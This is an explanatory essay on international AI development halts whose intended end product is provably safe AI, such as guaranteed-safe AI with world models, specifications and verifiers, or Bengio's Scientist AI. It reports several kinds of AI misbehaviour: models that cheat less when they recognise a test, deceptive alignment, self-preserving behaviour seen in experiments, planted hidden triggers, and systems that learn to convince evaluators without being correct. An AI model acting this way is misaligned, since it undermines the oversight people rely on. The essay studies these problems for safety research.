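# Provably safe and non-agentic AI as the intended product of a development halt

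## What a development halt is and why it would need an end product

A development halt is an agreed international stop to building AI beyond some level of capability or computing power. It would mainly affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and leave many weaker or narrower systems alone. No such agreement exists yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one version in detail, a global moratorium that might begin as a short pause and then last for years, decades or even centuries. Enforcement would rely largely on controlling the specialised chips needed to train frontier models. Work on narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue, and more kinds of work would be permitted as people came to understand AI better.

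A halt that is not meant to be permanent needs an exit condition, which is what someone must show, or the parties must agree on, before development may resume. Barnett and Scher would lift their proposed halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for getting there, and their table of pros and cons lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of halting. Time alone will not produce the knowledge needed for that confidence, so someone has to work on it during the halt.

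Some advocates of a halt therefore want it to have an end product, a different kind of AI whose safety people could check in ways that aren't possible with today's AI. There are two main candidates. Guaranteed-safe AI would be used only if it had a mathematically checkable bound on the harm it might do. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would estimate how probable statements are and pursue no goals.

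### How current models come by their goals

Developers do not write a frontier model's goals into it line by line. They build the model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, a neural network (a large web of adjustable numerical connections) receives billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths to improve later predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers a question or attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check,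 such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Developers turn a trained model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that controls what the model is asked and how its answers are used. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a recorded talk, Bengio compares the process to training an actor, who learns first to imitate people and then to please them. Imitation might give the model typical human aims, including staying alive, and reinforcement learning might add more. Bengio offers this as a plausible hypothesis for the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments, and that level of confidence seems right.

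This problem is generally called misalignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including within the limits people have set for it, and a misaligned model is one that does not. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions from philosophers, who disagree about where the fault lies. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define misalignment as having goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The difference matters for testing, because testers observe a model's behaviour, while much of the worry is about its goals.

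An AI system can be misaligned without having any drive to survive. Sometimes the training score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases the score is fine, but the model learns something the developers didn't intend. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

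### Tests and proofs

Testing a system means running it in some chosen situations and seeing what happens. A proof starts from stated assumptions and derives a conclusion about every situation they cover, including situations nobody has tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, illustrates the limits of testing with a self-driving car. If the car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average, with failures occurring independently, would still have about a 37% chance of passing that test. Reaching the usual 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention. These estimates also hold only while road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point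 out that other drivers may start driving more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

Proponents of provably safe AI compare it to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the claim that theory can provide a kind of assurance that trial and error does not. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, because engineers could describe the behaviour of their materials mathematically, and it is an open question whether anyone can describe the surroundings of a powerful AI system that well. A proof replaces doubt about untested cases with doubt about the proof's assumptions.

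Testing for unwanted goals has a problem that a larger sample doesn't fix. In the coin example, "fetch the coin" and "go to that spot" require the same moves as long as the coin stays put, so scores on those levels can't show which goal the system has, however many levels there are. The researchers separated the two goals by moving the coin. That works when someone thinks of the right variation and the system can't tell the trial from real use. A system that could tell might behave well to pass the tests and differently afterwards, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical methods struggle to rule this out, because any evaluation assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. Adding checks also helps less than one might hope. Two checks that each miss one failure in a thousand will both miss only one in a million if they are independent,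 but they aren't independent if a system that recognises one as a test can also recognise the other, which it probably can.

This used to be mostly a theoretical concern. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not show whether the model acted differently as a result. A blogger, cheema (2026), makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticizes Anthropic for publishing little on the size or even the direction of the effect.

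*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers a little evidence on that effect, from a quick experiment it calls very tentative. Another Anthropic model, given a task that invited cheating, cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the model's predecessor (57% against 53%). If the result holds up, an evaluation that the newer model recognised could understate its cheating nearly fivefold. None of this shows that a model is hiding a long-term plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal, but also holds that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable. But the effect makes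 a clean test result weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere, and developers now rely heavily on such evidence when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a halt with a new kind of AI as its product needs all of the following:

1. Present methods cannot give enough assurance for AI much more capable than today's.
2. A different design could give it.
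3. Researchers can finish that design within the time a halt can last.
4. The halt's own rules leave the design buildable.
5. People can deploy the finished design, and unsafe rivals will not displace it.

The conclusion is that governments should agree on a halt and spend it building that design.

For today's agents, something close to premise 1 is the official view in Britain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that these systems will always behave as intended, and that several of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening. But "cannot yet" is a weaker claim than "cannot". Dalrymple and colleagues think the failure of extensive research so far suggests that the problem is fundamentally hard, but they allow that a better theory of how networks generalise,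 together with a better view of their inner workings, could make empirical bounds substantially stronger. If only the weaker claim holds, a halt might do as much good by giving existing methods time to improve, and advocates of a new design have to show that it would provide that guarantee sooner or more surely.

The step from premise 1 to the conclusion also depends on an unstated judgement about how much to risk when assurance is missing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that misalignment in the ordinary sense, meaning some unintended goal or behaviour, is far too weak to imply that AI would disempower humanity. An agent would do that only if it wanted something so strongly that getting it outweighed whatever disvalue it attached to human disempowerment. A reader who finds this persuasive can accept premise 1 and still think a halt excessive. Bengio replies with the precautionary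 principle, which favours caution when the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. Barnett and Scher go further and regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they see the missing assurance as close to decisive.

If premise 1 is false, this reason for halting disappears. The plan fails if any of the other four premises is false, even if the danger is as great as the advocates fear.

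Suppose first that no different design could give the assurance (premise 2). Nobody could then meet the halt's exit condition, so the halt would either become permanent, which its advocates did not propose, or last until the parties gave up and went back to the methods they had stopped.

Or suppose the design is possible but slow to develop (premise 3). Halts weaken over time. Barnett and Scher worry about changes of government, and say that an agreement would have to be more durable than the Iran nuclear deal. They also worry about algorithmic progress, which steadily lowers the computing power a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, to use an invented rate, hardware a thousand times too weak at the start would be strong enough after ten years. They note that the rate may well fall during a halt, because ideas get harder to find and rogue groups would lack resources.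 If the halt broke down while the verification method was half-finished, the method would be of little use, and frontier training would resume with the old techniques, perhaps among more groups than before.

The rules of the halt could also forbid the AI it is meant to produce (premise 4). A limit on computing power applies to a training run whatever the resulting model is for. Bengio wants Scientist AI to serve, among other things, as a guardrail that rejects dangerous actions by other systems, and says that monitors much less capable than the agents they watch will eventually be overrun. So a capable predictor may need training on a scale that the halt prohibits. Barnett and Scher allow for an exception, a secure and closely monitored international project, but they list the conditions for it as an open research question.

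Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to satisfy together. To make a halt last, Barnett and Scher consider discouraging research on better algorithms, since such research makes secret violations easier. But research on a new AI design is, in large part, research on algorithms. Stricter rules would give the project more years but permit fewer experiments, so an advocate has to show that the same set of rules would both make the halt last long enough and leave the work legal.

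Finally, the design might exist but make no difference (premise 5). Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that solving the technical problems is not enough if the solutions "are not globally implemented", and they argue that guaranteed-safe systems could remain competitive with systems without guarantees. If they are wrong, ordinary agents would have the advantage as soon as the restrictions ended, and anyone who deployed them would gain on competitors who did not. The restrictions would then have to stay in force to protect the product, which again raises the problem of how long a halt can last.

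The plan works only if premises 2 to 5 all hold, so it is at most as likely to work as the least likely premise, and usually less likely. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together about a 41% chance. These numbers are made up, but someone can be fairly optimistic about each step and still think the plan is more likely to fail than succeed.

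That would not settle whether to halt. Other proposals would use the time to align present systems, enhance human intelligence, or build institutions that can manage the technology. Someone who favours a halt for one of those reasons does not need guaranteed-safe AI or Scientist AI, but still needs a version of premise 3, because these things also take time.

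## Halt proposals that name a new kind of AI as their end

Published proposals for a halt describe the ban in much more detail than the conditions for ending it. One campaign group asks for provably safe AI, others ask for AI that is safe by design or for controllable tools, and several only require that experts be confident. No major proposal names guaranteed-safe AI or Scientist AI as the condition for ending the halt. The five-premise argument therefore mostly combines a halt that one group wants with a design that another group is working on, and the two are not always compatible.

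The older kind of condition for ending a halt is confidence in safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) builds on an earlier proposal for a moratorium above a set amount of computing power until experts and policymakers are confident that they can develop and deploy the restricted systems safely. Later proposals usually give only slightly more detail about what should produce that confidence.

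### Proposals that describe the AI they want

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) comes closest to asking for one of the two designs. It would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless the developer can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. An international agency would approve new training runs for models above a much smaller size (the group suggests a billion parameters) and would approve releases after testing. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

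PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* words its condition for ending the pause in two ways. One passage would end it on a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, in both the technical and the democratic sense. Another would end it when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". Either condition could be met without the other, since experts might agree without a proof, or most of them might consider a proof irrelevant.

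PauseAI also wants a way to approve some large training runs during the pause, so that researchers can learn from bigger systems if they can ensure those systems are safe. A new design would probably need that exception. But an experiment on a new design partly tests whether it is safe, so a strict agency could refuse the runs needed to find out. If alignment research stalls, PauseAI would fall back on augmenting human intelligence through other technologies.

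*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the nonprofit ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. In the second, they build international institutions that keep those measures from collapsing. In the third, humanity develops a science of intelligence, with ways to measure it, and "safe-by-design AI engineering". The intended product is transformative AI under human control, but the plan does not specify a design.

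The first phase depends on four conditions, which the blogger starship006 (2024) lists and criticises as costly and probably unpopular. One is that no AI improves other AIs. Read strictly, this could stop researchers from using AI to help build the safer kind. Another is that no AI becomes superhuman at general tasks, so any new design built during this phase would have to be fairly weak.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a preferred alternative in the most detail. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees the most danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the total computation behind any model's output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any AI system had used when he wrote, and would also cap how fast models run. Developers of systems high in all three properties would be liable for harm even if they were not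 at fault, unless they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable.

Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI". It includes general, passive "oracles" that answer questions, which are close to what Bengio wants from Scientist AI, and systems made of several components that people can monitor. These multi-component systems take more engineering than a single giant network, but Aguirre argues that computing caps would make them the more practical choice. If so, a halt could remove the giant network's main advantage as well as give developers more time to build a safer design. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent, which counts against the plan.

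People would build Tool AI while Aguirre's restrictions were in force, and perhaps indefinitely, but its arrival would not end the restrictions. He leaves open whether humanity should ever build more independent systems, and would want deep scientific understanding and a worldwide discussion first. This kind of halt can be worthwhile without a finished new design because useful products stay legal throughout. But it has to last, and he expects computing caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

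### Proposals that leave the design open

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. Development of AI short of superintelligence could continue. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", which seems fair.

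Bengio signed too. Hardin reports that Bengio said in an accompanying comment that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". This requirement is stronger than consensus and applies to the design of the systems.

The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. It would prohibit any training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of PauseAI's and a thousandth of Aguirre's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times this limit. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.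 Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The draft also restricts research, which matters more for a new design than the computing limit does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. A single invention can save more, as the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did with a sevenfold reduction. They fear such surprises, and would also restrict other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would take a novel method, which any new kind of AI would be, as evidence of forbidden research.

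MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty says that the coalition's technical body may authorise specialised training runs, including for narrow safety purposes. MIRI also hopes that the world will use the halt for research into "the safe design of superhuman minds". So the draft doesn't rule out Scientist AI or guaranteed-safe AI, but their developers would depend on officials' discretion. Someone who wanted a halt in order to develop a new design would probably want the treaty itself to permit that work.

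A related draft defines the banned technology by its abilities. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prohibits superintelligence "by any means" and defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A predictor without goals might meet that definition if it were knowledgeable enough and connected to a scaffold that asked it for plans and executed them. Showing that a system has no goals would therefore not be enough to establish that the treaty permits it.

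Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field that has solved problems for years, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the AI. A new design could meet these conditions, and so could today's methods if they improved enough. The procedure for ending the halt might matter as much as any of the conditions. According to MIRI, the United States and China would form the initial executive council, which would change the agreement by consensus, with a review conference every three years. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place even after a flawless proof of safety, or leave the agreement on 12 months' notice without waiting for one.

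Some people at the institute would rather spend a halt making humans smarter than designing a new AI. The draft's main text does not mention this plan, but its conditions would suit it equally well, since smarter researchers could build the track record and form the consensus. The plan is a serious alternative because it does not require anyone to know now which design will work.

The main new proposal of 2026 is a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, but *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Progress continues under the deal while researchers work on alignment.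 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The end product is superintelligence, but the plan doesn't specify a particular design for it.

*A short summary of AI 2040* discusses a complete stop, called Plan S. The main worry is that treaties don't last forever. The START nuclear arms treaties, for example, fell apart after thirty years. If a race is going to restart, the summary favors an early restart under good conditions. But it considers Plan S better the more stable the deal is, and the less it would help to build more capable AI early in the deal. Anyone who expects safety to come from a different design has some reason to doubt that more capable models of the present kind would help much, and so to lean towards the full stop, unless those models are needed to develop the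 new design.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes would trigger a pause by judging the risks unacceptable. Presumably the same institutes could later judge them acceptable again.

### Four readings of "provably safe"

"Provably safe AI" can be read in at least four ways, so if a treaty made it the condition for ending a halt but didn't define the term, the parties would be left arguing about whether the condition had been met.

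The narrowest reading is a proof about code. Someone specifies exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that it always does so. Aguirre gives the example of proving that a human can shut a program down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI will extend it to the software around a neural network and even to AI itself. But most of the harm people worry about happens outside the program. A system whose shutdown command is proven to work could still talk its operators out of using it. Developers might satisfy this reading fairly soon, but doing so would justify rather little.

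Guaranteed-safe AI aims for a proof, based on a world model, that limits the harm a system can do if the model is right. If such a proof is the condition for ending a halt, the parties must agree on the model as well as the proof. Two governments that distrust each other can run the same proof checker and get the same answer, but they can't use it to find out whether the model leaves out something important.

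A guarantee can also be a statistical bound. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. The reason could be a proof or a record of tests, as with the expected failure rates that engineers publish in other safety-critical fields. Test records have the same limits as the self-driving car's failure-free miles, and nobody can collect one directly for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The parties would also have to agree on an acceptable probability. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% chance of extinction, and Bengio, talking to Wiblin, rejected even 1%, but the parties could still disagree widely about what number to accept.

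The Statement on Superintelligence, the institute's draft and one of PauseAI's two wordings rely mainly on expert consensus. Consensus depends on what people believe, so it could form without a proof if alignment methods kept working for years, and a valid proof might not produce it if experts disputed the assumptions. This makes it the most flexible of the four and the easiest to contest, because somebody has to decide who counts as an expert and how many must agree. The statement, a single sentence, specifies neither. Scientists' agreement also wouldn't settle whether the public wants the technology. In *Pause World*, Elmore imagines a treaty leading to democratic oversight of how much AI people should build, a question that would remain even after a perfect proof.

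### Whether a demand for proof could make the halt permanent

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) objects that a temporary pause would probably be extended by default if developers had to prove their systems safe. He sees no way to prove this strictly, especially for an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. Without a breakthrough in understanding how neural networks work internally, he doubts that developers could meet the standard even in decades. He also thinks that enforcing a ban for that long would plausibly require a global police state, so he considers an endless halt dangerous in itself.

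A temporary halt can become permanent. Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a permanent phase-out. But biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed it under safety guidelines, without having proved that the work was harmless. This suggests that a halt is easier to end when its exit condition is modest.

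PauseAI responds to a related worry, which it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that fear of AI might grow until all development became taboo and humanity lost the benefits for good. The group proposes stating clearly, in advance, the conditions under which development should resume. This is a good answer to Bostrom because a government that wanted to prolong the ban out of habit or fear would have to explain why it was ignoring a condition that developers had met.

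Stating a condition does much less to answer Barnett's objection, because the condition ends a halt only if somebody can satisfy it. PauseAI acknowledges in its own proposal that alignment may be unsolvable, and holds that nobody should ever train such systems in that case. This position is coherent for someone who thinks the alternative is extinction, but it means accepting that the halt might be permanent.

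How serious this problem is depends on how the condition for ending the halt is read. A proof about code is attainable, but requiring only that would allow the release of systems that might still be dangerous. A consensus could form as evidence accumulated. Barnett's objection is strongest against requiring a proof that covers an AI's effects on the whole world, so advocates who want such a proof need to show that it is achievable before they make a treaty depend on it. They could also set different conditions for different uses, so that a system with a proof for one limited task would be allowed while the general ban remained.

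### What the designers themselves ask for

Bengio's own treaty proposal, which he described to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026, is milder than any of these halts. Countries would agree to develop any advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits. A group of countries could start without waiting for the rest of the world. To meet the safety commitment, he suggested Scientist AI "or whatever else we have strong assurances for", so the treaty would also allow other designs. It needs no exit condition because it contains no general ban.

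The second and third commitments are there because Bengio does not think a safe design is enough. The guarantee he is working towards would cover harm an AI does of its own accord, but not harm people do with it. In the same conversation with Wiblin, he said that AI-driven concentration of power is now probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. By that reasoning, it would be too early to end a halt as soon as somebody finished Scientist AI.

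His most urgent request is that AI companies not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation, since a system that only appears honest could pass its faults on to its successors. The request overlaps with ControlAI's condition against AIs improving AIs and with the ban in Plan A, and it would leave most other development alone.

Bengio is going ahead with his work on Scientist AI without waiting for a halt. He told Wiblin that the project needs more computing power and more engineers to move faster over the next year or two. By signing the Statement on Superintelligence, he also supported a prohibition on the most powerful systems.

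Work on guaranteed-safe AI has also begun without a halt. The British research agency ARIA funds one such programme. Its revised plan, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, starts from the observation that AI agents now write software far faster than people can verify it, and aims to close that gap with AI-enabled modelling and formal verification. The programme therefore uses the progress that a halt would stop, although it could keep its current tools if the halt left existing models in use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed-safe systems to be able to compete with systems without guarantees. If they are right, guaranteed-safe systems have less need of a halt to protect them.

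## How guaranteed-safe AI is meant to work

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Bengio, coined the name in 2024 for several research programmes with much the same structure. In each, developers would have to show outsiders how they reached their bound on harm.

### The guarantee and its three parts

The bound comes from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the relevant part of the world. For a controller that runs a power grid, it might describe how demand varies, how fast generators respond and how often lines fail. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it could be that the chance of a blackout within a year stays below one in a thousand. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the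 world model.

The guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of the specified harm under the world model. It doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out, and it holds in reality only as far as the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define the approach formally. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the AI's possible actions, given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the score falls in a permitted range, which society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

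The world model returns a set of distributions because modellers often don't know the right probabilities. If engineers know only that a line fails in 1% to 3% of storms, the model can include the whole range, and the bound has to hold throughout it. The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err towards allowing too many possibilities.

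"Harm" needs a definition too. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for ARIA's programme, gives a sample specification: the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Because the comparison is with doing nothing, the controller isn't held responsible for harm caused by a storm, but a controller that stands by during a preventable accident would also meet the specification. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a different definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. If the default is normal service, standing by might count as harm, so much depends on who picks the default.

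Unlike the reward that developers use in reinforcement learning, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. A system that maximises an unlimited reward can always gain by seeking more of it, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to remove that incentive.

How difficult this is depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does what the old one did and lacks certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model only has to describe the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Its world model would have to cover the climate and the ecosystems that depend on it. Both would count as guaranteed-safe AI, so a regulator could learn very little from the label alone.

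### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component from weak to strong. Each of the three columns below has its own scale, so a level 5 world model isn't comparable to a level 5 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
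| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
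| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
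| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Its definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits level 7, where estimates would converge on the right answer with unlimited computing power. Dalrymple also counts level 7 as guaranteed-safe in a later version of the programme plan. But a level 7 estimate can be badly wrong on the day of deployment, without anyone knowing by how much. If governments made guaranteed-safe AI the exit condition for a halt, they would probably want to exclude that level, or at least argue about it.

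Ideally, engineers would write the world model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well or can control. For messier surroundings, an AI would have to help. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is human-readable code that simulates uncertain events. Or a neural network could learn to estimate how probable many rival theories are, given the data, which is the approach Bengio favours. Researchers have made some early progress on learned models that people can also analyse formally. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which researchers could measure how much error a learned model's simplifications introduced.

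One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more roughly. But a high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. If the simulator is only level 1, even a level 10 proof is about a model that nobody can inspect.

Specifications are easiest to write for narrow tasks. Engineers already write them for collision avoidance in robots, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens is a realistic early goal. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. Developers could specify something easier to measure instead, but a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's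 law. A more capable AI therefore needs a more accurate specification, which is a difficulty because the guarantee is meant to make the most capable systems safe.

### Testing, interpretability and proofs about networks

Testers check a sample of situations, but Dalrymple wants the bound to hold for every starting condition in an infinite family, such as every combination of demand and weather within stated limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users still found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone can also plant a hidden trigger in a model, which testers would find about as hard to detect as breaking a code. A valid proof that covered every input would also cover inputs containing the trigger.

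Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing. Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't depend on their success, because a network can remain opaque as long as the verifier can establish what its outputs would lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an alternative that would rely on interpretability, which is to extract a readable version of the AI's policy and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. They suspect that the policy will often be more complicated than the world model. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well. This seems right for chess, but they acknowledge that which approach is easier in a given domain is an empirical question. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for most of the domains that people worry about.

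Many papers also prove properties of a neural network by itself, typically that no small change to a picture will alter the label the network gives it. Like a proof about code, such a proof doesn't cover how the network's output affects the world. The same command to a generator might be harmless on one grid and cause a blackout on another, and a proof about the network alone can't distinguish the two cases.

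### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple's plan combines the components into what he calls a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only after it has passed verification. First, groups of stakeholders discuss which risks they would accept in return for which benefits, and a fine-tuned AI model turns the discussion into proposed additions to the specification. Other models interview scientists, read papers and analyse data, and propose additions to the world model. All the proposals go into a version control system, like those programmers use to track changes to code, and people review each one before it becomes part of the world model or the specification.

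A second group of AI systems then produces the controller and the evidence for it. One process trains the controller to do its job well and to be easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, that situation can become a new training example. Another AI searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes the bound. If a small, formally verified proof checker accepts the certificate, people can decide to deploy the controller. Otherwise, the search continues or the controller goes back for more training.

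All of these AI components start as copies of a frontier model, which is another reason the work could continue during a halt only if existing models stayed in use.

Proving in advance that a controller is safe in every possible situation may take too much computation. Checking each action just before the controller takes it requires less. For this method, the system also has a backup controller that only brings the grid to a safe state and keeps it there. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup would still be very likely to succeed afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The check on the previous action has already shown that the backup can probably recover from the current state.

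A monitor also compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions. Suppose the model allows demand to rise by at most 5% in ten minutes, but demand actually rises by 9%. The proof no longer applies, even though the controller has not malfunctioned, so the monitor switches to the backup. Turning the system off wouldn't work, because a grid needs a controller, as does a moving self-driving car.

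The backup's guarantee also needs a world model, and reusing the one that has just failed would be unsafe. In the example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a model with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of core safety rules. This is reasonable as long as reality stays within the weaker assumptions and the monitor notices the problem in time. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann treats the main controller, monitor and backup as one system and would certify their combined behaviour.

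### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose an AI proposes a grid controller together with a function V, which assigns a number to every state the grid can be in. The checker confirms that:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V one step later, with this controller in charge, is no higher than it is now.
- V is 0.001 in the state where the grid starts.

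The chance that the grid ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most 0.001, according to the model.

The proof stops the clock when the grid first enters an unsafe state, so that V keeps the value it had there. The average of V starts at 0.001 and can't rise at any step, so it is at most 0.001 at any later time. If q is the chance that the grid has become unsafe by that time, the unsafe cases contribute at least q to the average, because V is at least 1 in each of them. The other cases can't offset this, because V is never negative. So q is at most 0.001. This holds however long one waits, so the chance of the grid ever becoming unsafe is also at most 0.001.

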